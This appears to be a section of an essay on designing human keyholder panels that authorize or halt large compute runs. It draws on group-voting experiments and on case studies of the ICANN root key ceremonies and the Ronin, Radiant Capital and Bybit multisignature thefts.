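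Later analysis makes the 2011 result look less discouraging. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, reanalysed three published data sets and found that the average estimate became more accurate in 72% of Lorenz and colleagues' trials and in 68% of those from the 2017 network experiment. The third experiment, by Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, was the most like a real meeting because people could also discuss their answers freely by text, and there the figure was only 55%.

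### Why votes behave differently

Unlike an average, a yes-or-no vote can't settle between two opinions. When people see how others have voted, those in the minority are the most likely to switch, so the majority usually grows whether it is right or wrong. Becker and colleagues tested this in 60 trials with 20 people each. They used questions with two possible answers, such as whether more or fewer than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives. People answered, saw the others' answers and answered again, and earned more for being right.

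In groups that started with a correct majority, the share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. In groups that started with a wrong majority, the share fell by 6.3 points, even though individuals who began with the wrong answer were more likely to change it (21% did, compared with 13% of those who began with the right one). In one trial, a 53% majority for the wrong answer grew to 74%.

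Enlarging a majority doesn't change the result under simple majority rule, but it can easily do so under the higher thresholds that suit a compute veto. Suppose an illegitimate request needs five approvals out of seven and initially has four. If each of the three objectors independently gives way with probability 0.2, and the four approvers keep their votes, the request passes with probability 0.49. The designer chose a high threshold so that a few doubters could block a run, but discussion puts pressure on those doubters to give way.

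Exchanging estimates before a vote doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one trial from the 2017 experiment, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Their average improved from 435 to 466 after they saw each other's answers. But if they had voted on whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories, the share voting for the wrong answer would have grown from 74% to 84%. Some people with high estimates moved toward the group and fell below 600, while most of those with low estimates moved up but stayed below 600.

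Becker and colleagues show that the majority tends to grow unless the line falls between the group's initial median and its final average. About 21% of the individual estimates in their data fell in that range. If designers set the line at a randomly chosen person's estimate, the majority should therefore grow about 79% of the time.

One recommendation is to average estimates instead of voting where possible. Keyholders could do this when a rule depends on a quantity, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run. But one captured keyholder could then change the result by submitting an absurd number. Taking the median prevents this but loses the advantage over voting, because the median is over the limit exactly when most of the estimates are. A reasonable compromise for nine keyholders is to drop the two highest and two lowest estimates and average the other five. Two captured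 keyholders then can't push the average outside the range of the honest estimates.

Many authorizations don't depend on a single quantity, so the experiments on votes are a better guide to them than the more encouraging ones on estimates. Becker and colleagues advise people who must vote to do so independently. But their participants saw only each other's answers and had no private evidence to exchange, so the experiments support hiding votes during a discussion more strongly than they support having no discussion.

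### Speaking in turn

The order in which people speak also affects the result. Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, fitted one model to four experiments on yes-or-no questions. In three of them people answered one after another, and in the fourth they all answered at once and then revised. The chance that a person answers correctly is

(1 − w) · I + w · x² / [x² + (1 − x)²]

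where I is the chance of being right alone, x is the share of others who gave the right answer, and w is the weight on their answers. The squares mean that people follow a clear majority more than in proportion to its size. When people speak in turn, w rises with the number of people who have already spoken.

To reproduce the in-person experiments, Yang and Grenier used a strength of influence at which three earlier speakers count as much as a person's own judgment. The table applies the same strength to five keyholders. In the lower rows, the request is illegitimate but so well disguised that each keyholder would recognise it as illegitimate only 40% of the time.

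| | Separate votes | Votes aloud in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Competence 0.8: majority right | 0.942 | 0.861 |
| Competence 0.8: majority right if the first speaker is wrong | 0.819 | 0.498 |
| Competence 0.4: majority right | 0.317 | 0.368 |
| Competence 0.4: at least four wrongly approve | 0.337 | 0.468 |
| Competence 0.4: all five wrongly approve | 0.078 | 0.212 |

On the easier requests, voting in turn lowers the majority's accuracy by about eight percentage points, even though the later speakers are slightly more accurate than they would be alone. Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt observed both effects in their 2021 experiments. The extra correct votes are mostly in groups whose majority would have been right anyway, while a mistaken first speaker can turn a correct majority into a wrong one.

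On the disguised requests, voting in turn makes the majority slightly more likely to be right, because a keyholder who sees through the disguise and speaks first can persuade others. Yang and Grenier found the same reversal for counterintuitive questions. The small gain in accuracy doesn't justify open voting for a compute veto, because keyholders also agree on the wrong answer more often. If authorization needs all five approvals, voting in turn makes a disguised request nearly three times as likely to pass.

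The model also predicts that moderate influence makes groups more accurate on easier questions if everyone answers at the same time. This may not apply to keyholders. People in the model draw a fresh private judgment each time they revise their answers, so repeated rounds give the group new information. Keyholders who reread the same file would be more likely to repeat their old mistakes.

### A procedure for authorizations

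The following procedure is meant to collect each keyholder's separate evidence without letting one person's conclusion sway the others. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on compute requests. The times are rough allowances for nine keyholders and exclude the time needed to read the file.

1. **Private written judgments.** Before any contact, each keyholder writes down a vote, a level of confidence and the main reasons, and sends them to a secretary who has no vote. This preserves a judgment that the discussion cannot have influenced, and Yang and Grenier recommend the same precaution. It takes about 20 minutes. The step is failing if different keyholders use the same phrases, or if first votes almost never differ even on difficult test requests.

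2. **Unshared evidence.** Each keyholder lists anything relevant that the others may not know. The secretary circulates all the lists at once, and the panel discusses each keyholder's list for the same length of time before anyone argues for a verdict. This counters the habit of discussing only common knowledge. Every item should name its source, so that the panel notices when two items come from the same log. At five minutes per keyholder, the step takes 45 minutes. The secretary can count how many listed items the panel actually discusses. If it skips many of them, or only a few people contribute, the discussion may be worse than none.

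3. **Senior members last.** The chair, and anyone else whom the others tend to follow, presents evidence and opinions after everybody else. In the example above, a mistaken first speaker cut the majority's chance of being right from 0.82 to 0.50. The step takes no extra time. It is failing if the others' second votes match the senior member's first vote much more often than their own first votes did, particularly when the senior member was wrong.

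4. **Separate subgroups.** Nine keyholders can hold the discussion in steps 2 and 3 as three groups of three, so that a mistake in one group doesn't reach the other six people. Because the groups meet at the same time, the discussion takes about 15 minutes instead of 45, but it needs three secretaries. Identical conclusions for identical reasons are a warning that the groups share a hidden source or have been in contact. A panel of five is too small to divide usefully.

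5. **A secret second vote.** The keyholders vote again without seeing each other's votes, and the secretary records both rounds. Secrecy protects people who still disagree, and the two records show what the discussion changed. Voting and writing a short reason take about ten minutes. The step is failing if second votes are more unanimous than first votes but no more accurate on requests whose correct answer is known.

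Whether to use subgroups depends on how well the keyholders share evidence. The next table uses the earlier example of nine keyholders who each have one clue.

| | Everyone shares | One person shares in each discussion |
|---|---|---|
| One discussion among nine | 0.933 | 0.797 |
| Three discussions among three | 0.902 | 0.872 |
| No discussion | 0.890 | 0.890 |

Subgroups are about three percentage points less accurate than a single discussion when people share everything, but more than seven points more accurate when only one person in each discussion does. They are therefore the safer choice for a new panel. If its records show that nearly everyone contributes, the panel can move to a single discussion. In either case, the secretary should count the nine individual votes rather than three group verdicts, because three verdicts would be easier to capture.

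Larger panels must spend more time or hear less from each member. With 21 keyholders, step 2 would take 1 hour 45 minutes in a single meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some bodies are too large to deliberate well.

The designer must also decide in advance what to do when the two votes give different results. Always using the first vote would ignore whatever the keyholders learned from deliberating, but if the second always decides, a growing majority could sway the remaining keyholders until the request has enough approvals. With permission keys, a sensible rule is that the second vote decides, but if a request passes only on that vote, each keyholder who switched to approval must name the evidence that changed their mind. If they can name only their colleagues' opinions, the request waits for further review.

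This exception makes wrongful refusal somewhat more common, so it suits cases where wrongful authorization would do much more harm. It can also become a formality, and more vague or copied explanations would be a sign of that. To keep the vote secret, the secretary can pass on the explanations without names and seal the signed originals for a later audit.

### A version for urgent stops

The full procedure takes too long if a run already in progress may be dangerous. A quick conference call before the vote would be a poor substitute. Suppose three of seven stop keys are enough to halt a run, and each keyholder alone would recognise an illegitimate run with probability 0.8. If the keyholders vote separately, they fail to stop an illegitimate run 0.5% of the time. If they announce their votes in turn on a call, with the same strength of influence as before, they fail 8.3% of the time.

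In an urgent case, the keyholders should therefore vote first and talk afterwards. Each receives the alert separately and has a fixed time, perhaps ten minutes, to vote alone. The voting form has one line for evidence the others may lack, and they can't see what is written there until the first round ends. The run halts as soon as the third stop vote arrives.

If only one or two keyholders have voted to stop when the time runs out, everyone sees the lines of evidence, without names, and has five more minutes to vote. The earlier stop votes remain in force, so this second round can only add stop votes. It lets a lone keyholder who has noticed something important alert the others, but it also makes wrongful stops more likely. If each keyholder wrongly votes to stop a legitimate run 5% of the time, about 30% of false alerts would go to a second round, where a persuasive but mistaken line could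 halt the run.

A wrongful stop does limited damage if the run has saved its progress and can resume soon. The panel should therefore begin the full procedure within a day of any stop, and resuming the run should require the same number of approvals as a new request. All seven keyholders write new private judgments for this review, including those who voted to stop, because they had only minutes to consider the evidence. If reviews overturn most stops, the alerts are probably too sensitive or too vague. If keyholders often miss the ten-minute limit in drills, the panel needs a longer limit or more people on call.

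## Records of real keyholder groups, and tests before use

There are no public results for keyholders judging compute requests, but other groups have shared control of valuable keys for years. Since 2010, volunteers from around the world have helped guard a master key of the internet, and many cryptocurrency businesses require several people to sign large transfers. In the cases below, the trouble came from a safe, a travel ban, a custodian or a screen that many members shared.

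### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so computers can check that an answer is genuine. Each signature depends on a key higher up, and the chain ends at a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in secure hardware at two sites in Virginia and California. About every three months, it holds a ceremony to activate the key and produce the signatures for the next quarter.

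IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, requires three of the seven "crypto officers" assigned to the site to activate the hardware (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). Seven other people hold shares of a recovery key, and restoring it takes five of them. As of November 2026, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers, who live in 13 countries, along with the seven recovery shareholders and 12 backups. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, may serve.

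Candidates volunteer by submitting a statement of interest. When a place falls vacant, IANA looks for someone with integrity and sound judgment, tries to keep the group diverse, and runs a background check. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, strong technical knowledge is not the main requirement. IANA may retire officers after five years, but it replaces at most one per ceremony for length of service.

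A faulty safe delayed the fortieth root key signing ceremony, in February 2020, by a few days. Staff found the fault the day before the ceremony was due, and the safe held essential material (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). A locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020).

The next ceremony was due in April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most international travel. Three of the seven Virginia officers lived in the United States, but only two of them could attend on the planned date. Without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have begun to fail worldwide in July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options, from a normal ceremony to suspending the signatures. ICANN chose a ceremony in California with seven people in the room and the officers taking part remotely. Four officers sent staff the keys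 to their safe deposit boxes so that the staff could act as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three.

If each officer were independently unavailable 10% of the time, a site would have fewer than three of its seven officers about once in 5,700 ceremonies. The forty-first ceremony had a shortage because the pandemic kept nearly everyone at home at once.

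ICANN handled the emergency openly, but it could have bypassed the officers. One early option was to drill open their deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020), an engineer on the mailing list where IANA proposed this, objected that using the officers' credentials without them would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. A compute veto with a similar emergency route would be only as secure as that route, since an operator could declare an emergency to avoid a refusal. The operator would also have less time to improvise, because the chip licences that Petrie proposes would expire within days, whereas ICANN had about three months.

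The ceremonies also depend on shared hardware. ICANN made a root key in 2023 but retired it because the devices holding it were no longer supported, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. It made a new key in 2024 and switched to it on 11 October 2026. The switch went as planned, though four days later ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

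### Three cryptocurrency thefts

Ronin is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions, built for the video game *Axie Infinity*. In 2022, moving money off it required signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, ran four of them. The Axie DAO, a separate organisation, ran another, and in November 2021 it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a period of heavy demand. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody withdrew the permission. As Ronin's *Back to Building* explains, attackers who broke into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022 could therefore obtain all five signatures. Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later. The FBI put the loss at $620 million, according to UPI (2022).

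If an attacker could capture each of nine validators independently with probability 0.05, the chance of capturing five or more would be about 0.00003. But one company's systems gave access to five signatures, so an attacker with a 0.05 chance of breaking into that company would be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) called the small number of validators the root cause, and Sky Mavis soon began adding more. This diagnosis is incomplete, because twenty validators would be no safer if one company could sign for most of them. Sky Mavis also raised the threshold from five to eight. It had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind, and a higher threshold makes that problem much worse. If each validator were independently out of service 10% of the time, too few would be available 0.09% of the time at a threshold of five and 23% at a threshold of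 eight.

Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending platform, required signatures from three of eleven people, according to Halborn's *Explained*. In October 2024 it lost more than $50 million to attackers who used three developers' devices. The Record reported that these developers were trusted, long-standing contributors who lived in different places and kept their keys on separate hardware. But one developer had sent colleagues a file for feedback, and it infected several of their devices, according to SecurityWeek. The three developers' screens then showed harmless transactions while they signed harmful ones, and Radiant's usual checks found no obvious discrepancy.

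Radiant then changed its rule to four signatures out of seven, as CryptoSlate's *Radiant Capital teams with US law enforcement after $50M DeFi hack* reported. If attackers captured each signer independently with probability 0.05, the new rule would make a successful attack about 80 times less likely. It would help much less if another malicious file circulated among all seven signers.

The largest theft was from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025. Bybit's signers approved transfers through a web application from a supplier called Safe. Attackers compromised the supplier, so the signers saw a normal transfer on their screens while they approved a different one. DSHR's Blog's *Software Supply Chain Attack* (2025), which collects several investigators' findings, does not give the number of signatures required. The security firm Verichains found the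 altered software when it examined three signers' computers. Requiring more signatures would probably have made little difference, because every signer relied on the same false display.

Bybit's signers had a second display on their hardware wallets, the small devices that held their keys. It showed the real transaction, but in a form that was hard to check. Keyholders need an independent way to see what they are about to authorize, in a form they can read.

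Losses continued in 2026. Hacken's *Radiant's Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack* cites the company's second-quarter report, which counted 67 incidents and $764 million in losses, with 88% from operational failures. That category covers much more than failures of shared signing, so the figure gives no failure rate for threshold systems.

### How far these cases apply to compute

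The three thefts show how a threshold can fail but not how often, because a theft of $1.5 billion makes the news, while a group that refuses a suspicious transfer may never mention it. Nobody knows how many groups used similar arrangements safely over the same period, or how many attacks their thresholds stopped.

ICANN has held roughly sixty public ceremonies for the DNS root key since 2010, at about four a year. Even if nobody misused the key at any of them, the misuse rate could still be as high as about 5% per ceremony. Because the ceremonies are routine, they also can't show how the officers would respond to a determined attacker.

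Signing also differs from judging legitimacy. Crypto officers witness a ceremony and attest that it followed the rules, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. Cryptocurrency signers check that a transfer is the one their organisation intended. A compute keyholder has to make the same kind of check, but must also decide whether the intended use is allowed, often from incomplete evidence. These cases are therefore good evidence about custody, displays and absences, but very weak evidence about keyholders' competence, which a designer has to test.

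### Trial requests

A trial request is an invented or past request whose correct answer the testers know. It should look exactly like a real one, and the keyholders should learn it was a trial only after they vote. The testers must be independent of the operators, and approval of a trial must not be able to start a real run. Keyholders should never approve a request because they suspect it is a test, since an attacker could encourage that suspicion.

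Some trials should include misleading files, and the testers should score those trials separately, because a wrong vote can result from the keyholder's judgment, the way the panel uses its evidence, or the evidence itself.

| File given to the keyholders | What a good panel does | What repeated failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Votes correctly | The keyholders need training, or some need replacing |
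| Operator's report misleads, but another source contradicts it | Notices the conflict and investigates | The panel is ignoring its second source |
| Every source misleads | Usually gets it wrong | The panel needs a new source of evidence |

Replacing a keyholder for failing the last kind of trial would be unfair, because even a perfect reader would fail it. That trial is meant to identify forgeries that the current evidence cannot expose. Trials should also include legitimate requests with false warnings attached, because a panel could avoid the other failures by refusing every request.

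At least one trial should copy the Bybit failure by showing keyholders one request on their usual screen and a different one on their independent display. The keyholders pass if they notice the difference and report it before anyone signs.

The full deliberation procedure takes about 75 minutes, so sixty trials a year would take each keyholder about 75 hours, plus time to read the files. To reduce that time, many trials can stop after the private first vote, which is enough to measure competence and estimate error correlation. Testing the discussion requires the full procedure.

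Trials measure how keyholders respond to a forged file, but not how often a real operator will submit one, so the designer has to estimate that frequency separately.

### Dissent and changed votes

Besides both rounds of votes, the panel should keep the reasons for any dissent, so that later reviewers can check whether a dissenter noticed something that the majority missed. For example, ICANN's board approved the first replacement of the root key in 2018 with one vote against and one abstention (Murphy 2018, *KSK vote was NOT unanimous*). Avri Doria, who voted against, published a statement warning that there was no external, peer-reviewed study of the risks.

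A complete lack of dissent is a warning sign. Suppose each of seven keyholders independently refuses 5% of legitimate requests. At least one would refuse about 30% of these requests, and all seven would approve ten in a row only about 3% of the time. Such a run could mean that the keyholders are copying someone, or that they are more accurate than anyone thought. Trial requests with misleading files can help distinguish these explanations.

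In trials, the testers can also count how often discussion changes votes for better or worse. They should count meetings rather than individual votes, because votes that change in the same meeting are not independent. Suppose discussion changes the number of correct votes in 20 meetings. If it were equally likely to help or harm, it would lower the number in 15 or more of those meetings only about 2% of the time. A panel that gets fewer correct votes after discussion in 15 or more of the 20 should move to smaller groups or separate voting.

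### An inventory of what keyholders share

Some dependencies between keyholders are too dangerous to discover through voting errors. A designer can look for them directly by listing the things that two or more keyholders share and asking what would happen if each one failed.

| What keyholders may share | What to ask | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Can anyone else use this key, perhaps through an old permission? | Ronin |
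| Files and contacts | Could one message infect several keyholders' devices? | Radiant Capital |
| Software and displays | Does everyone see requests through the same program? | Bybit |
| Hardware | Would one fault or the end of support disable several keys? | Root key |
| Travel and communications | Could one event keep several keyholders away? | Root key |
| Employers and funders | Who could threaten or reward several keyholders? | |
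| Advisers | Do they consult the same person or AI model? | |
| Evidence | Which sources ultimately rely on the operator? | |

The next step is to count how many votes each shared item could affect. With a five-of-seven threshold for permission keys, five corrupted votes are enough to grant permission, and three disabled keys are enough to block it. Shared items can also reach either number in combination. Sky Mavis's four validators were one short of Ronin's threshold, and the old permission supplied the fifth signature.

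Keyholders may not know about every connection, so the designer should verify their answers. IANA makes its recovery shareholders prove every year that they still possess their shares. This helps detect lost shares but can't show that nobody else has access, so a compute panel should also review every standing permission.

### After a membership change

A panel's past results are evidence about the people who were on it at the time. All seven officers at the root key's Virginia site started in 2022 or later, so the site's record before 2022 comes from different people.

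Replacing one of seven keyholders changes 6 of the panel's 21 pairs of members. Replacing two changes 11, and replacing three changes 15. A new member should therefore complete the inventory and judge a set of earlier trials before casting a real vote. The testers can then compare the newcomer's errors with the other members' recorded first votes to see whether the newcomer and the others tend to fail on the same files, without retesting the whole panel. This works only if the testers keep those files secret.

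A new or updated AI adviser or signing program can affect every keyholder at once, so the whole panel should run fresh trials.

### Which results should change the panel

The designer should choose the response to each possible result before testing begins, when nobody has a reason to explain the result away. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* takes this approach for the root key, sorting incidents into classes with set actions. It treats unavailable officers as a medium-level incident. A compute panel could use the following rules.

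| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Somebody else can use a keyholder's key | Replace the key immediately, and the member if they allowed it |
| One shared item can corrupt enough votes to authorize a run | Suspend authorizations until the keyholders no longer all depend on it |
| One keyholder often misjudges sound files that the others judge correctly | Train and retest that keyholder, then replace them if the errors continue |
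| Nearly all keyholders fail on the same misleading files | Add an evidence source that could expose the deception |
| Illegitimate requests pass with only the minimum number of approvals | Consider raising the threshold |
| Legitimate requests often fall one approval short | Consider lowering the threshold |
| Too few keyholders respond in time | Add backups, or lower the threshold for permission keys |

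To choose between a new source of evidence and a higher threshold, the designer should count the approvals in each wrongful authorization. Suppose the threshold is five of seven and the panel wrongly authorizes two trial requests. A threshold of six would have stopped both if each got exactly five approvals. But if all seven keyholders approved both requests, no threshold would have stopped either, and the panel needs better evidence. Even if a higher threshold would have stopped the errors, the designer should weigh it against the extra wrongful refusals and test it on new requests, because a threshold chosen to fit old results will look better on them than it really is.

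Replacing a member also takes more evidence than one bad score. Suppose seven equally good keyholders each misjudge sound files 10% of the time. On 40 such files, each keyholder has about a 4% chance of making eight or more errors. If their errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the seven will do so. Eight errors are therefore a reason to retest a keyholder on new files, but not to dismiss them. The panel should, however, act at once on evidence of bribery or a shared key.

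### Why a clean record proves little

A panel that makes no mistakes in a few trials may still be unsafe. The table shows the highest error rate compatible with a clean record over n trials, at the usual 95% confidence level. A panel with that error rate would pass all n trials only 5% of the time, so the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Illegitimate trial requests, all refused | Highest compatible rate of wrongful authorization |
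|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A panel that wrongly authorizes 2% of illegitimate requests would pass 30 trials without a mistake more than half the time. If one such authorization could cause a disaster, 30 clean trials are far too few to show that the panel is safe.

The table also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers make 30 trials from ten variants each of three basic forgeries, and the panel's results on variants of the same forgery have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for the effective number of voters also applies to trials, and these 30 are equivalent to only about five and a half independent ones. Thirty different forgeries would be much better evidence, though they take longer to prepare.

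Trials give little protection against capture. They can also include only the deceptions the testers thought of, so the designer should pay outsiders to invent others. After the Ronin theft, Sky Mavis similarly offered up to $1 million to researchers who reported weaknesses in its systems.
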